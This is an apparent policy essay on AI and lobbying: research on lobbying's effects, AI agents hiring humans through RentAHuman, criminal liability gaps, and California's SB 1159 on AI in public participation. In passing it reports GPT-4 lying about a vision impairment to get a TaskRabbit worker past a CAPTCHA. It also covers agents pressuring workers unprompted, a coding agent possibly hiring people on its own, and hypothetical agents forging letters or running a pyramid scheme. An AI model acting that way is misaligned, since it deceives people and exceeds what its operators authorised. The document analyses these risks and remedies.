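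Camp and colleagues describe two other experiments that fit their conclusion. In one, phone calls from an interest group's staff did not win legislators over, though there was some evidence that constituents' calls did. In the other, lobbying a legislator's staff worked over dinner but not in the capitol building. Supplying facts, which a language model can do without limit, is therefore the part of lobbying with the least demonstrated effect. Relationships seem to matter more, and an AI system would need a person to meet staff over dinner.

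### When the legislator's office uses a model

The same experiment suggests a different way to influence legislators. If they trust what their own staff tell them, they may also trust a model their staff use.

Legislators with few staff already rely on outsiders. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) cites a study of state bills which found that the legislatures with the fewest resources copied the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. Lobbyists offer their research and drafting for free. A language model offers similar help for very little money, and Sanders and Schneier think a single tool might do as much for an office as several extra employees.

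Some governments have begun to use AI to write and analyze laws and regulations. In 2024 the US House Clerk's office was using it to speed up cost estimates and to understand how new bills relate to existing law. Ohio has used an AI tool since 2020 to revise its administrative rules. In 2023 legislators in a Brazilian municipality passed a law without knowing that ChatGPT had written it.

Language models could weaken lobbyists, because a legislator's office that can draft its own bill has less need of theirs. A small office could also ask a model who would gain from a proposed definition, though it would have to consider the model's own slant. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which tests six commercial models as advisers on real Romanian bills, cites earlier research in which most such models leaned left on tests of political orientation. A legislator who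 is skeptical of a lobbyist's memo because she knows who paid for it may be less skeptical of a summary from her own office's software.

The companies that build the models might also gain influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer can decide which positions its models will argue for, and could therefore favor one side even if both had equal access to them. They also say cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals. Nay made the same point about nonprofits and individual citizens, but added that campaign donations arguably matter more than anything a language model can write.

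### Whether lobbying changes policy

Each of these experiments concerns a single step in lobbying. Whether better lobbying would change many laws depends on how much lobbying changes them now, and the best-known study of that question found that lobbying usually changes very little.

For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) picked lobbyists from federal disclosure reports, with more active organisations more likely to be chosen, and asked each about the most recent issue they had worked on. They did this to avoid judging lobbyists by their famous victories. The method gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees social workers could charge in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

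Little happened on most of the issues. If interest groups exist to produce change, the researchers wrote, they are "a surprisingly ineffectual lot". Many proposals died because nobody paid attention, and others met enough opposition to end in stalemate. Whether a side was defending existing policy was one of the best single predictors of its success, and a better one than how much money it had. According to a review by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, campaign contributions and lobbying budgets had little relation to the outcome, for single groups or for whole coalitions.

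Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues later argued in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* that each side usually included both rich and poor groups, so the groups with the most money often did not win. The Cato review adds that money did buy a place in the contest. Issues that mattered mainly to poor people were absent from the congressional agenda.

Money spent on lobbying may have been useful even if it is only weakly linked to results. If one coalition hires ten lobbyists because its opponents have hired ten, the policy may not change, but neither side could safely have hired fewer. If everybody adopts AI, both sides might likewise produce more memos and amendments without changing the resulting laws. And if most proposals already fail for lack of attention, large numbers of machine-written ones would make attention scarcer still.

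Lobbyists who defend the status quo can serve their clients even when no policy changes, because their clients want policy to stay the same. AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block Change* interprets the study's findings this way. Suppose a bill would cost a company $50 million a year and has a 10 percent chance of passing. Lobbying that cuts the chance to 8 percent is worth $1 million a year to the company on average. This effect would be hard to detect afterward, because the bill would very likely fail with or without the lobbying.

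Defenders of existing policy also have less to do. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found in the same sample that they engaged in far fewer activities than those who wanted change. They mainly need to notice threats in time, and language models do this monitoring cheaply. A company that once followed Congress and two states could now follow Congress and all fifty states, and ask its human lobbyists to step in only where a bill looked dangerous.

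The study is a less reliable guide to microlegislation. A two-word change to a definition doesn't need public attention, and it meets no opposition if nobody understands it. Baumgartner and colleagues relied on lobbyists to name the issues they were working on, and could not estimate how often a lobbyist with something to hide named a different one, though they left out lobbyists for hire partly because they expected them to be less open. McKay looked at individual amendments and did find that money improved their chances. If AI gives lobbyists more power over legislation, it may do so first through changes this small, and a study that relies on lobbyists' own accounts could miss some of them.

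## AI agents that hire people

A language model can draft an amendment, but it needs a person for several other parts of political work, such as having dinner with a legislator's staff. A person has a legal identity, so she can open a bank account or put her name on a non-profit's incorporation papers. She can also sign petitions and speak at public hearings. An official who would ignore a stranger may listen to her if she lives and votes nearby.

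OpenAI reported that in a test before its release in 2023, GPT-4 asked a worker on the gig site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Since February 2026, AI agents have had a marketplace designed for hiring people.

### How an agent hires someone

The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani co-founded the marketplace, RentAHuman, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). People create profiles with their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent can search the profiles and post tasks through a REST API, a standard way for programs to exchange requests over the web. It can also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Human clients can use the website.

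RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* describes how hiring works. The client specifies the task, the place and the proof it wants. People apply, and the client chooses one or lets an agent choose. The worker does the job and sends the proof, and once the client approves it, the site releases the payment from escrow. At launch, workers were paid in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. By July, payments went through cards and bank transfers, according to a lawyer who signed up as a worker for JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

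One of the first listings on RentAHuman offered $100 to hold a sign in a crowded place reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign". Wilkins, in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?*, calls holding signs in public the site's "go-to gig", and RentAHuman now sells sign campaigns on its front page. *Web stranica na kojoj AI agenti zapošljavaju ljude*, from the Croatian news site tportal, lists attending meetings among the tasks advertised in February. In *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, the company says it has handled requests to organise a local event. These tasks aren't inherently political, but a campaign needs people to do all three.

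### Who is really hiring

RentAHuman's workforce figures are its own claims. It reported 10,000 users within 48 hours of its launch and, by one account, more than 776,000 in July. It now claims over 787,000 profiles on its front page. People who sign up don't necessarily find work, and the early figures may not match the number of visible profiles. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that researchers could find only 83 profiles when the site claimed more than 70,000 people.

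In February, Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered his labor to AI agents for $5 an hour. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that no agent contacted him, so he applied for jobs himself. He got no answer about one that paid $10 to listen to a podcast and tweet about it. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. When Rogers hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. A third job, putting up flyers, fell through. After two days he had earned nothing, and every job he tried was advertising for an AI start-up.

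Even when an agent hires someone, people may be doing much of the agent's work. In March an agent called Lobsty Klawfman offered a Mexican content creator $270 to release a lobster into the sea. Its anonymous operators told Wilkins that the agent had thought of the idea and made almost all the decisions. But the agent couldn't see photos or video, so the operators told it what the worker had sent and what was missing, and it then scolded him. The worker complained that he had spent two days on the job without being paid, but the operators said they had sent the money.

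By October most clients were openly human. Liteplo told El País that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, also cites a count of 779 listings by Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT. Of these, 676 were labelled "human", 72 were labelled as an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other". YeckehZaare warned that the public data could not verify the labels, and a study from February suggests this is a serious problem.

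### What 303 listings asked for

On 20 February 2026, two independent researchers downloaded every listing available through RentAHuman's public interface. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) describes these 303 listings, which clients had posted over the previous two weeks.

The two researchers each read all the listings and independently judged which ones raised a security concern. They disagreed about 24, and their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86 out of 1. They discussed the disputed listings, counted any they still couldn't agree on as harmless, and then sorted the worrying ones into six groups.

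| What the client wanted | Listings | Share of 303 | Median price per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a fact, place or person | 12 | 4.0% | $10 |
| Open email or financial accounts | 8 | 2.6% | $13 |
| Follow or comment on social media | 5 | 1.7% | $1 |
| Join financial sites through referral links | 5 | 1.7% | $4 |
| Pose as someone else at work | 4 | 1.3% | $60 an hour |
| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | 0.3% | $60 |

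The groups add up to 35 listings, or 12 percent. Later in the study, Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 abusive listings, or 17 percent, without explaining the difference.

Some of the 35 look harmless. Seven of the 12 listings in the largest group asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Another asked for photographs of a glacier. Mehta and Deshkumar also include an agent's request for someone to meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink, and describe the request as having "no apparent human review". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes what is evidently the same listing in full. It asks for someone to bring a Pepsi to "my human David", so the man was the agent's own operator.

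Other listings in the table are plainly dishonest. One client wanted a native English speaker to impersonate a software engineer in job interviews and daily meetings, with "discretion and confidentiality". This is the closest match in the study to a paid speaker at a hearing, since the client wanted someone to appear in person under false pretences. Another client offered to pay 500 people $1 each to follow a social media account. Platforms look for fake followers by their behaviour, so real people who are paid to follow an account are harder to spot.

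Ordinary gig sites have had a similar mix of abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research which found that about 30 percent of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse such as creating accounts in bulk. RentAHuman's share was lower, even on the higher count. RentAHuman is new in letting a program do the hiring from start to finish.

The median listing offered $25 per worker, and more than a third offered under $10. Clients pay per person, so a $12 task with 100 places could cost $1,200. Very few clients had paid anyone. Workers had filled either 2.4 or 0.8 percent of the 12,049 places in the 303 listings, depending on which of the study's figures is right. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a job and sent a screenshot with his application, but the client never accepted or paid him. Escrow does not protect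 a worker who does the job before the client hires him.

### Why the employer label tells workers nothing

Mehta and Deshkumar could tell how each listing was posted because the server gives every client an identifier that depends on how it logged in. Clients posted 204 listings through the website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP, so about a third (99 of 303) came through software interfaces.

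The share of employers that are AI could be lower or higher than a third. A person can use an API key, and someone may approve everything an MCP agent posts. An agent can also operate a web browser and look like a human visitor. Some of the 99 do seem automated. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, under three different names, one of them "Claude". Several listings told workers to send results to a web address that only works on the client's own computer, a mistake a program is more likely to make than a person.

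Each listing also has a field for the type of client, which was "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through software. Two of the others were marked "other" and one "founder". A worker could not use the field to distinguish a person typing on the website from a program posting every half minute. If the site still labels clients this way, the 87 percent of listings marked "human" in YeckehZaare's later count may include many posted by agents.

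The study has some weak evidence of agents acting on their own initiative. An account called "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant inside a programmer's editor, posted seven tasks for software and design work. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that such an assistant might hire people without the programmer knowing, but the programmer may have told this one to post the tasks.

### Who is responsible for what the worker does

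An agent can divide a job so that no worker understands the whole of it. The lawyer writing for JURIST imagines someone telling an agent to find out everything about a person's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to note when somebody leaves a building, another to photograph a second address and a third to record which car is parked at night. Each errand looks innocent, and only the agent and its operator see the combined results.

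Criminal law has long covered people who use others in this way, and Krook, a legal scholar at the University of Antwerp, explains the rule mainly from English cases. Someone who commits a crime through a person who doesn't know what is going on is as guilty as if he had done it himself. The unknowing person is called an *innocent agent* and goes free. In the old case of Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder.

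The rule works in the stalking example because a person gave the order and meant harm, but it fails when the agent itself chooses the illegal means. In Krook's example, a user tells an agent to make a lot of money. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme and hires people on the freelance site Fiverr to register a company and run its meetings. The workers may not know that the scheme is illegal, the user didn't intend a crime, and the developer didn't foresee one. The agent arranged everything, but it has no legal personality and cannot have a guilty mind in law, so nobody is responsible. The example is plausible, since agents have already put pressure on people without being told to.

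Krook considers five situations, including one where nobody can identify the operator and one where agents hire other agents. In each, he asks whether the user, the agent, the developer and the worker would be liable. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, for a user who orders a crime. Ten depend on what the person knew or intended, or on negligence, and nine are no. Five of those nine are for the agent itself, which no court could convict in any of these situations, so the count makes the gap in liability look wider than it is.

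The size of the remaining gap depends on what an operator ought to foresee. Krook accepts that negligence could fill part of it as the risks become widely known. By late 2026, a company that gives an agent a payment card and an open-ended goal would struggle to argue that trouble was unforeseeable. But many crimes, including most frauds, require intent or knowledge, so negligence would not be enough.

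Krook proposes new offences to close the gap. Users and workers would be strictly liable for commonly known risks, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove intent or negligence. Developers would be strictly liable for harm to society at large. He rejects punishing the agent, because a user could start another copy.

Strict liability makes sense for the user, who sets the task, pays for it and can read the agent's records. It is much harder to justify for the worker, who typically earned $25 or less on RentAHuman and couldn't tell whether a machine had hired him. Krook himself notes that when the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can find, so they have a strong incentive to charge him. The law already covers workers who deliberately avoid asking what a suspicious job is for.

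It is also unsettled whom a worker can sue for breach of contract if the client doesn't pay. JURIST notes that it might be the agent's developer, the company that owns the account or the platform.

### Twenty speakers at a rezoning hearing

None of these studies and news reports documents an agent hiring people for political advocacy. Mehta and Deshkumar list no political category. The closest example is a task Pérez Colomé found in Porto, which paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Someone did it, but the listing gave no reason, and nothing connects it to a cause. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that political hiring hasn't happened, because the February study covered two weeks of public listings and the researchers could not see private messages between clients and workers.

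Suppose the logistics firm that wants its field rezoned for a warehouse gives an AI agent a budget and tells it to get the council's approval. The agent decides to hire twenty residents to speak in favour at the hearing.

| Step | Who can do it | How it could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Read the application and write talking points | The agent | Several speakers use the same odd phrases |
| Advertise, choose speakers and brief them | The agent | Opponents see the listing, or a rejected applicant mentions it |
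| Pay | The agent, from an account that a person or company opened | Bank and platform records |
| Sign the speaker card | A consenting person | The clerk checks the address |
| Speak and answer questions | A consenting person | A councillor asks who is paying, or a neighbour recognises an outsider |
| Stay silent afterwards | All twenty people | One of them tells a friend |

The agent would replace the middlemen. At the price Crowds on Demand quoted in New Orleans, twenty speakers would cost $13,000, of which the speakers would get at most $4,000. In October, a person received $70 for holding a sign in Budapest for two hours for an artist trying out RentAHuman. At that rate, twenty speakers would cost $1,400 plus any fee the site charges. A firm that can afford a warehouse can also afford $13,000, so the saving is unlikely to change what it does. The saving would matter more to a sponsor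 with little money or many hearings to fill.

Finding local people would be harder. If all of RentAHuman's 787,000 claimed profiles were real, American and evenly spread across the country, a town of 20,000 would have about 46 of them. The profiles list more than 100 countries, so the true number is probably a handful. Most of the twenty would have to travel from elsewhere, and a council has little reason to care about outsiders' views on a local field. They could claim to live in the town, but that would be easy to check. Hiring a crowd was easier in New Orleans, a large city with plenty of actors.

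Recruiting in public also makes secrecy difficult. In the February study, a typical listing drew 695 views and 29 applications, and the researchers read all of them without logging in, as a reporter could. The site's system of proof makes secrecy even harder, because a speaker who sends the agent a video of his speech to collect his money creates a record that he was paid for it.

Then there are the speakers themselves. If each had only a 5 percent chance of telling someone who made it public, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would talk is:

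1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

In New Orleans, one speaker was enough to expose the payments. If an AI agent told the speakers nothing about the firm, the firm's name would stay hidden for a while, but the speakers would still know that someone had paid them.

The gap in criminal law that Krook describes may not matter here, because paying someone to speak at a hearing may not be a crime. If it isn't, there is no offence for the innocent-agent rule to attribute to anyone. A disclosure rule like the one in New Orleans would be more useful. A speaker who didn't disclose that he was paid would break it even if he didn't know that his client was a machine or which company was behind it. The rule would not cover the company unless it also applied to whoever supplied the money.

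The firm could say that it only told the agent to get approval, and that the agent hired the speakers without being told to. That defence might fail under the "knew or should have known" test from the Entergy case. An agent's log could also record every listing, message and payment in order, making it more complete than any executive's texts and emails. The defence would be stronger without a log, so requiring operators to keep one would help investigators more than creating a new crime would.

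RentAHuman could also stop such listings before anyone applied. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple filters, based on keywords, prices and numbers of places, which together caught 51 abusive listings and wrongly flagged one. They wrote the filters after reading the same listings, so the filters would do worse on new ones, and clients could avoid them by choosing different words. A filter for public hearings would still catch clients who didn't disguise their requests, but it would also flag a residents' group that openly wanted help filling seats, so a person would have to review the flagged listings.

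A sponsor that used agents to fill fifty hearings at once would need a thousand speakers. At the same 5 percent rate, about fifty of them would reveal that they had been hired.

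## California's 2026 law on AI and public participation

On 30 September 2026, the governor of California signed Senate Bill 1159. It gives AI systems no right of their own to request public records, speak at public meetings or comment on regulations, and it forbids people from using AI to fake someone's participation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Sheppard's note *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026).

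State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced the bill on 18 February, a day after the Los Angeles Times published its investigation of the South Coast emails, though he had probably begun drafting it earlier. The bill's original findings, set out in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), cited British planning objections as proof of the threat and did not mention Los Angeles. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no vote against the bill in any committee or on the floor of either house.

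### What the new definition does

California's access laws give rights to a "person", an "interested person" or a "member of the public". When someone requests records, the agency must decide within ten days whether it has any that it must disclose. Another new law, AB 1821, changes this to ten business days. A local board must let members of the public address it at regular meetings. A state agency proposing a regulation must give interested persons a chance to comment, and an agency reviewing a project's environmental effects must consider comments that arrive on time.

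The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from these terms in seven laws. The laws cover public records, the Legislature's records, state meetings, local meetings, state rulemaking and administrative hearings, environmental review, and coastal planning. An agency may still read a comment that a machine sent on its own behalf, but has no duty to consider it.

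Agencies may never have had such a duty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed in *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) that no government agency was treating AI systems as people, so it was "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have".

The law's clearest effect may be on environmental lawsuits. Under the California Environmental Quality Act, someone who sues over a project can generally rely only on objections that "any person" raised with the agency before it decided. An objection submitted only by a machine would no longer count. The loss is small because a resident who agrees with the objection can send it under her own name.

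The Legislature's findings justify the exclusion partly on the grounds that AI systems lack qualities such as consciousness, moral agency and membership in the political community. Corporations aren't conscious either, yet the same laws expressly count them as persons. The findings also warn that machines could send more comments and requests than agencies can process. That reason is enough to justify the exclusion, whatever one believes about machine minds.

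The amendment to the Public Records Act is badly worded. The Act now defines "person" to include corporations and partnerships but exclude AI systems, robots and "other nonhuman entities", which read literally includes corporations. A court would almost certainly decide that companies can still request records, because the Act names them, but the drafters could have left the phrase out, as they did in the equivalent provisions of the other six laws.

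### Why the bill no longer covers lobbying law

Early versions of the bill also used the same phrase in amending the Political Reform Act of 1974, California's law on campaign money and lobbying. Lindsey Nakano (2026), a lawyer at the Fair Political Practices Commission, which administers the Act, pointed out in *Legislative Update* on 30 April that "person" in the Act includes companies, committees and other nonhuman entities, so the bill might accidentally affect duties under it. Read literally, the bill could have let a company argue that it was not a "person" who had to report its lobbying.

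The 9 June version of the bill no longer amended the Political Reform Act, and the enacted law doesn't either. The Assembly committee's analysis gives no reason for the change. The most likely reason is Nakano's warning, though the drafters could have addressed it by deleting three words. The Act is also unusually hard to amend because voters adopted it as an initiative. According to CalMatters, an amendment needs two-thirds of each house, must further the Act's purposes, and must reach the commission at least eight or twelve days before passage. The two-thirds requirement can't have been the obstacle, since nobody voted against the bill.

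Leaving the Political Reform Act alone was sensible in any case, because it mostly imposes duties on those who lobby or spend money on campaigns. Excluding AI from "person" there might only have created a loophole. In the access laws, which mostly give people rights, the exclusion limits who can claim those rights.

The Legislature separately strengthened the Political Reform Act, without mentioning AI. The September edition of Nakano's *Legislative Update* (2026) describes AB 1736, which the governor signed on 13 July. The act already barred lobbyists and lobbying firms from trying to create a "fictitious appearance of public favor or disfavor" for a proposed state decision, and from having messages sent to state officials in the name of an invented person or a real person who had not consented. AB 1736 extends both bans to the companies and groups that employ lobbyists.

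This rule applies whether a letter is typed by hand or written by a language model. But it binds only people and organisations that lobby the state, and it covers only messages sent to state officials and candidates. It probably would not have applied to letters sent to the South Coast board, a regional body, or to a town council deciding on a warehouse.

### "Nothing to enforce in the bill"

When the Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 24 March, Senator Roger Niello asked how it would have prevented the campaigns that prompted it. Cabaldon replied that "there's nothing to enforce in the bill", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026). He meant that the bill placed no burden on anyone and only relieved agencies of one. As an example, he said that a clerk faced with 7,200 video comments from synthetic people could, under the bill,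 move on to the next item.

The description was accurate at the time, but in June the Assembly committee had the bill amended to add a prohibition. Section 8319 of the Government Code now prohibits a person from knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a human being appeared before a government agency, sent it information or otherwise engaged with it. The section is separate from the seven access laws, and the committee intended it to cover every form of participation in government.

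Section 8319 does not specify a penalty or assign enforcement to anyone. The Legislature's lawyers normally note when a bill creates a crime, because local authorities bear some of the cost of prosecuting it. They made no such note for this bill, which suggests that they did not think it created a crime.

Prosecutors may be able to enforce the section indirectly. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General and district attorneys sue a business over any unlawful practice, even if the law it broke has no penalty of its own. They can seek up to $2,500 per violation. If that applies here, a consultancy that knowingly used AI to forge 1,000 letters would risk a penalty of up to $2.5 million. This is an inference from the general law, and no court has ruled on it.

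The prohibition has two larger weaknesses. The first is that it applies only if someone used AI, even though a resident whose name appears on a letter she never saw suffers the same wrong whether or not AI wrote it. The law defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Bonner's temporary worker, who invented his letters himself in 2009, would not have broken the prohibition, and the contractors who used a simple template program in 2017 probably would not have either. If CiviClick is right that AI did not write the South Coast emails, section 8319 would probably not have covered them even if every name was false.

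The prohibition also requires knowledge. A sponsor that pays for 20,000 letters and takes care not to ask where they came from has arguably not broken it. The broadband companies escaped liability in New York for a similar reason: investigators found no evidence that they knew of the fraud. There is a similar gap when an AI agent forges letters unprompted, because its operator didn't know and no court can punish the agent. A "knew or should have known" standard would cover more of these cases. It would also expose small groups to liability for a careless volunteer's actions, so legislators could reasonably have limited it to paid campaigns.

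### People who use AI to take part

Under the June amendments, the access laws do not stop a person from using AI, agents or robots for her own dealings with an agency, including through assistive technology for people with disabilities. This applies only if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

The law doesn't define ordinary participation. One letter about a gas heater rule clearly qualifies, while the more than 500 emails that one resident sent about an application in the English Midlands would not. Requests for records are harder to classify. The First Amendment Coalition, a California free-speech group that opposed the bill, gave the example of someone who uses AI to ask many agencies the same question for a statewide study. A reporter who did this with all 58 counties in one afternoon would be doing ordinary research,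 but much faster than usual.

Exceeding the limit would not make her requests illegal, because the definitions don't prohibit anything, but a county could claim the requests came from software and ignore them. A newspaper that made the requests in its own name would be less clearly protected, because the provision mentions only natural persons. The newspaper would still count as a "person" entitled to records, which should be enough.

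### How the law applies to four cases

The table shows how the enacted text applies to a forged letter, a letter written for a willing resident, a paid speaker, and a records request from an agent.

| What happens | Does section 8319 forbid it? | Does the new definition of "person" matter? |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant uses AI to write to an agency in the name of a resident who never agreed | Yes, if the consultant knows she did not agree | Probably not, because a person ran the campaign |
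| A resident reads and sends a letter that a platform's AI wrote for her | No, because she really did send it | No, and the law expressly protects her at ordinary volume |
| A sponsor pays someone to speak at a hearing as an ordinary resident | No, because a real person appeared | No |
| An AI agent requests public records | Only if someone knowingly uses it to pose as a human requester | Yes if nobody sent it, but not if it acts for a person |

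The law therefore does not restrict the main business of advocacy platforms. If a platform persuades 20,000 people to send one letter each, every sender is still participating at an ordinary volume. Cabaldon told the committee that the bill "does not in any way diminish mass engagement", as long as human beings do it at some point in the chain of command. Section 8319 also does not cover an invented memory like the one in Rachel Antell's draft. If she had sent that letter, it would have misrepresented her past, but she would still have been its sender.

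Section 8319 would still not cover the paid speaker if an AI agent had found him, written his speech and paid him. He is a human being who did appear, so any deception is about why he came. If the hearing were before a state agency and the sponsor employed lobbyists, the ban on a "fictitious appearance" of public support might apply. A city council would need its own disclosure rule, as New Orleans has.

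Sheppard reads the law as barring AI systems from requesting records "in their own right" while letting people use them to make requests. A clerk could not easily tell the two apart, because an agent would write much the same email whether it was following a resident's instructions or acting on its own. People or organisations were behind nearly every campaign described so far, so the new definition mainly covers a situation that has rarely arisen.

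### Telling a machine from a person

Agencies may apply the definition using a "disclosure verification tool" of the kind described in California's AI Transparency Act. According to the Assembly committee, that Act requires the developer of any generative AI system with over a million monthly users to offer a free tool that checks whether the developer's own system created or altered an image, video or audio.

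Text is not on that list. The tools might help a clerk who suspects a Zoom speaker is synthetic, if she guesses which company's system generated the voice or video, but they would not have helped the South Coast staff with 20,000 emails. Cabaldon acknowledged to the senators that text was the harder problem. Even a correct result would not determine whether a comment counts, because a resident who cannot speak may lawfully use a synthetic voice.

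Senator Suzette Martinez Valladares asked whether a local government might violate the First Amendment if it mistook a person's email for a machine's and excluded it. Cabaldon agreed that this was a central question and asked what recourse a misidentified person would have if agencies were right 99 percent of the time. He had earlier imagined a town that received 20,000 machine messages and 2,000 from a union's campaign. At 99 percent accuracy for both groups, the town would reject 20 messages from real people and accept 200 from machines.

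He told the committee that he would look at a standard or a safe harbour for agencies, but the enacted law contains neither. It also gives no special right of appeal to people whom an agency wrongly treats as machines. They could still sue under the existing access laws, but few would go to court over an ignored comment.

Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, argued that officials could identify machine comments accurately only by prying into who sent them. Californians may speak at local meetings under an alias and without giving their address. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could avoid answering an unwelcome records request by calling the requester an AI. Both groups argued that agencies could already narrow excessive requests, whether from a machine or a persistent local critic.

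The bill's supporters included the League of California Cities, many cities and counties, the Bay Area air district and the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network (2026). In a joint letter, associations of cities and counties warned that AI tools could misrepresent public opinion, crowd out real people and overwhelm agency staff. Michael Silva, the vice mayor of Vacaville, told the senators that a records request from a machine could delay the city's response to one from a journalist. The burden on staff is a strong argument for limiting records requests, which require someone to search for documents. It is a weaker argument for limiting comments, because staff can group and skim them, and a council that is unsure whether a person wrote a comment usually has time to read it.

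### Checking the sender

Other remedies focus on the sender. The mildest is the 2021 recommendation from ACUS, which advises federal agencies. It suggests that agencies use software to find duplicate comments and consider posting one representative copy of those that are identical. It also says that people whose names were misused should be able to have the comment anonymised or removed, even after the comment period ends.

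This would have helped Sarah Reeves, who could not get the false net neutrality comments in her family's names removed. It preserves anonymity and adds no requirements for honest commenters. But it helps only people who discover the misuse, and they may not do so until after the decision. Agencies can also ignore the recommendation.

In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Comment Integrity and Management Act, which dealt with mass and computer-generated comments and would have required agencies to check whether a human had submitted an electronic comment. The Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. Such a check would slow down a simple program, but a person could pass it and still paste in a forged letter.

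A confirmation email would be a better test of consent. The agency would send a link to the address on the comment and mark the comment as confirmed when someone clicked the link. This would have exposed LCX's fraud within hours, because the company had copied real people's details from a data breach, and many of them would have received a message about a comment they never made. It would have worked less well against the California student, since a program can open disposable email accounts and click the links.

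Some honest people would also miss the message or have no email address. To avoid excluding them, an agency could still read every comment for facts and arguments, whose value doesn't depend on who sent them, and leave out unconfirmed comments only when reporting how many people supported each side. Commenters could use a pseudonym if they gave a working address and the agency kept it private. Paper letters and phone calls would need their own check, perhaps a call back to a random sample.

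### Proving that someone is human

A stronger and more experimental remedy is a *proof-of-personhood credential*, a digital token that shows its holder is human without revealing which human. An issuer checks once, perhaps with an identity document or a body scan, that the applicant is a real person who does not already hold a credential. The holder's device can then prove to a website that it has a valid credential. In most designs, the device also produces a different code for each site, which stays the same every time the holder uses that site. An agency could therefore see that two comments came from the same person, but could not use the code to trace that person on other sites.

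Cabaldon mentioned a Californian biometric system of this type to the senators but said he would not endorse it yet. The system could limit each person to one counted comment while preserving anonymity, which neither a list of names nor an email address does well.

The credential would not show that its holder wrote the comment or believes it, and it would show that she lives in the town only if the issuer also certified her address. A sponsor could pay people to lend their credentials, as clients on RentAHuman offered $1 to anyone who followed a social media account. At that price, 20,000 comments would cost $20,000. A teenager acting alone could not afford that, but an industry that budgeted $8.2 million for its net neutrality campaign could.

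The credential could considerably burden honest people who lack a suitable phone or identity papers, cannot complete a biometric scan, or will not trust a company or government with their biometric data. If agencies required the credential, its issuer could decide who takes part in public life. These problems would be much smaller if the credential were optional and only one of several ways to confirm a comment.

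### Naming the people who pay

Unlike these checks, a disclosure law could reveal who paid for the South Coast emails or the letters about Paramount's merger. Two Supreme Court decisions largely determine what such a law can require.

Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for leaving her name and address off leaflets she handed out against a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the state's law because authors may have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as fear of retaliation, and because Ohio could prohibit fraud directly. A law that required all residents to put their verified names on comments would be open to much the same challenge. A council can give anonymous comments less weight, which is a good reason not to forbid them.

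*United States v. Harriss* (1954) concerned people paid to influence Congress. The Court upheld the federal lobbying law of 1946 but read it narrowly, to cover direct communication with members about legislation. It held that Congress could ask "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much", because legislators otherwise could not properly evaluate the pressure on them. The Court included pressure that lobbyists exerted "through an artificially stimulated letter campaign", and the contracts of 2009, 2017 and 2025 fit that description quite well.

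The two decisions are compatible because the laws imposed duties on different people. McIntyre acted for herself and mostly at her own expense, while the lobbying law applied to people who took or spent money to influence legislation. The Court in *McIntyre* distinguished lobbyists, whose undisclosed access to elected officials may create an appearance of corruption. A state could therefore let residents' letters stay anonymous but require the firm that organised them to report its client, its fee and the decision it wanted to influence. The federal disclosure law does not require this of firms that only run grassroots campaigns, and Senate Bill 1159 does not add the requirement.

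Such a law would still need limits. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state the names of their major donors. The state had seldom used the names to detect fraud, and donors feared harassment if the names leaked. A grassroots disclosure law would be more likely to survive a similar challenge if it applied only above a substantial sum, covered only money given for the campaign being disclosed, and exempted groups whose supporters face real threats.

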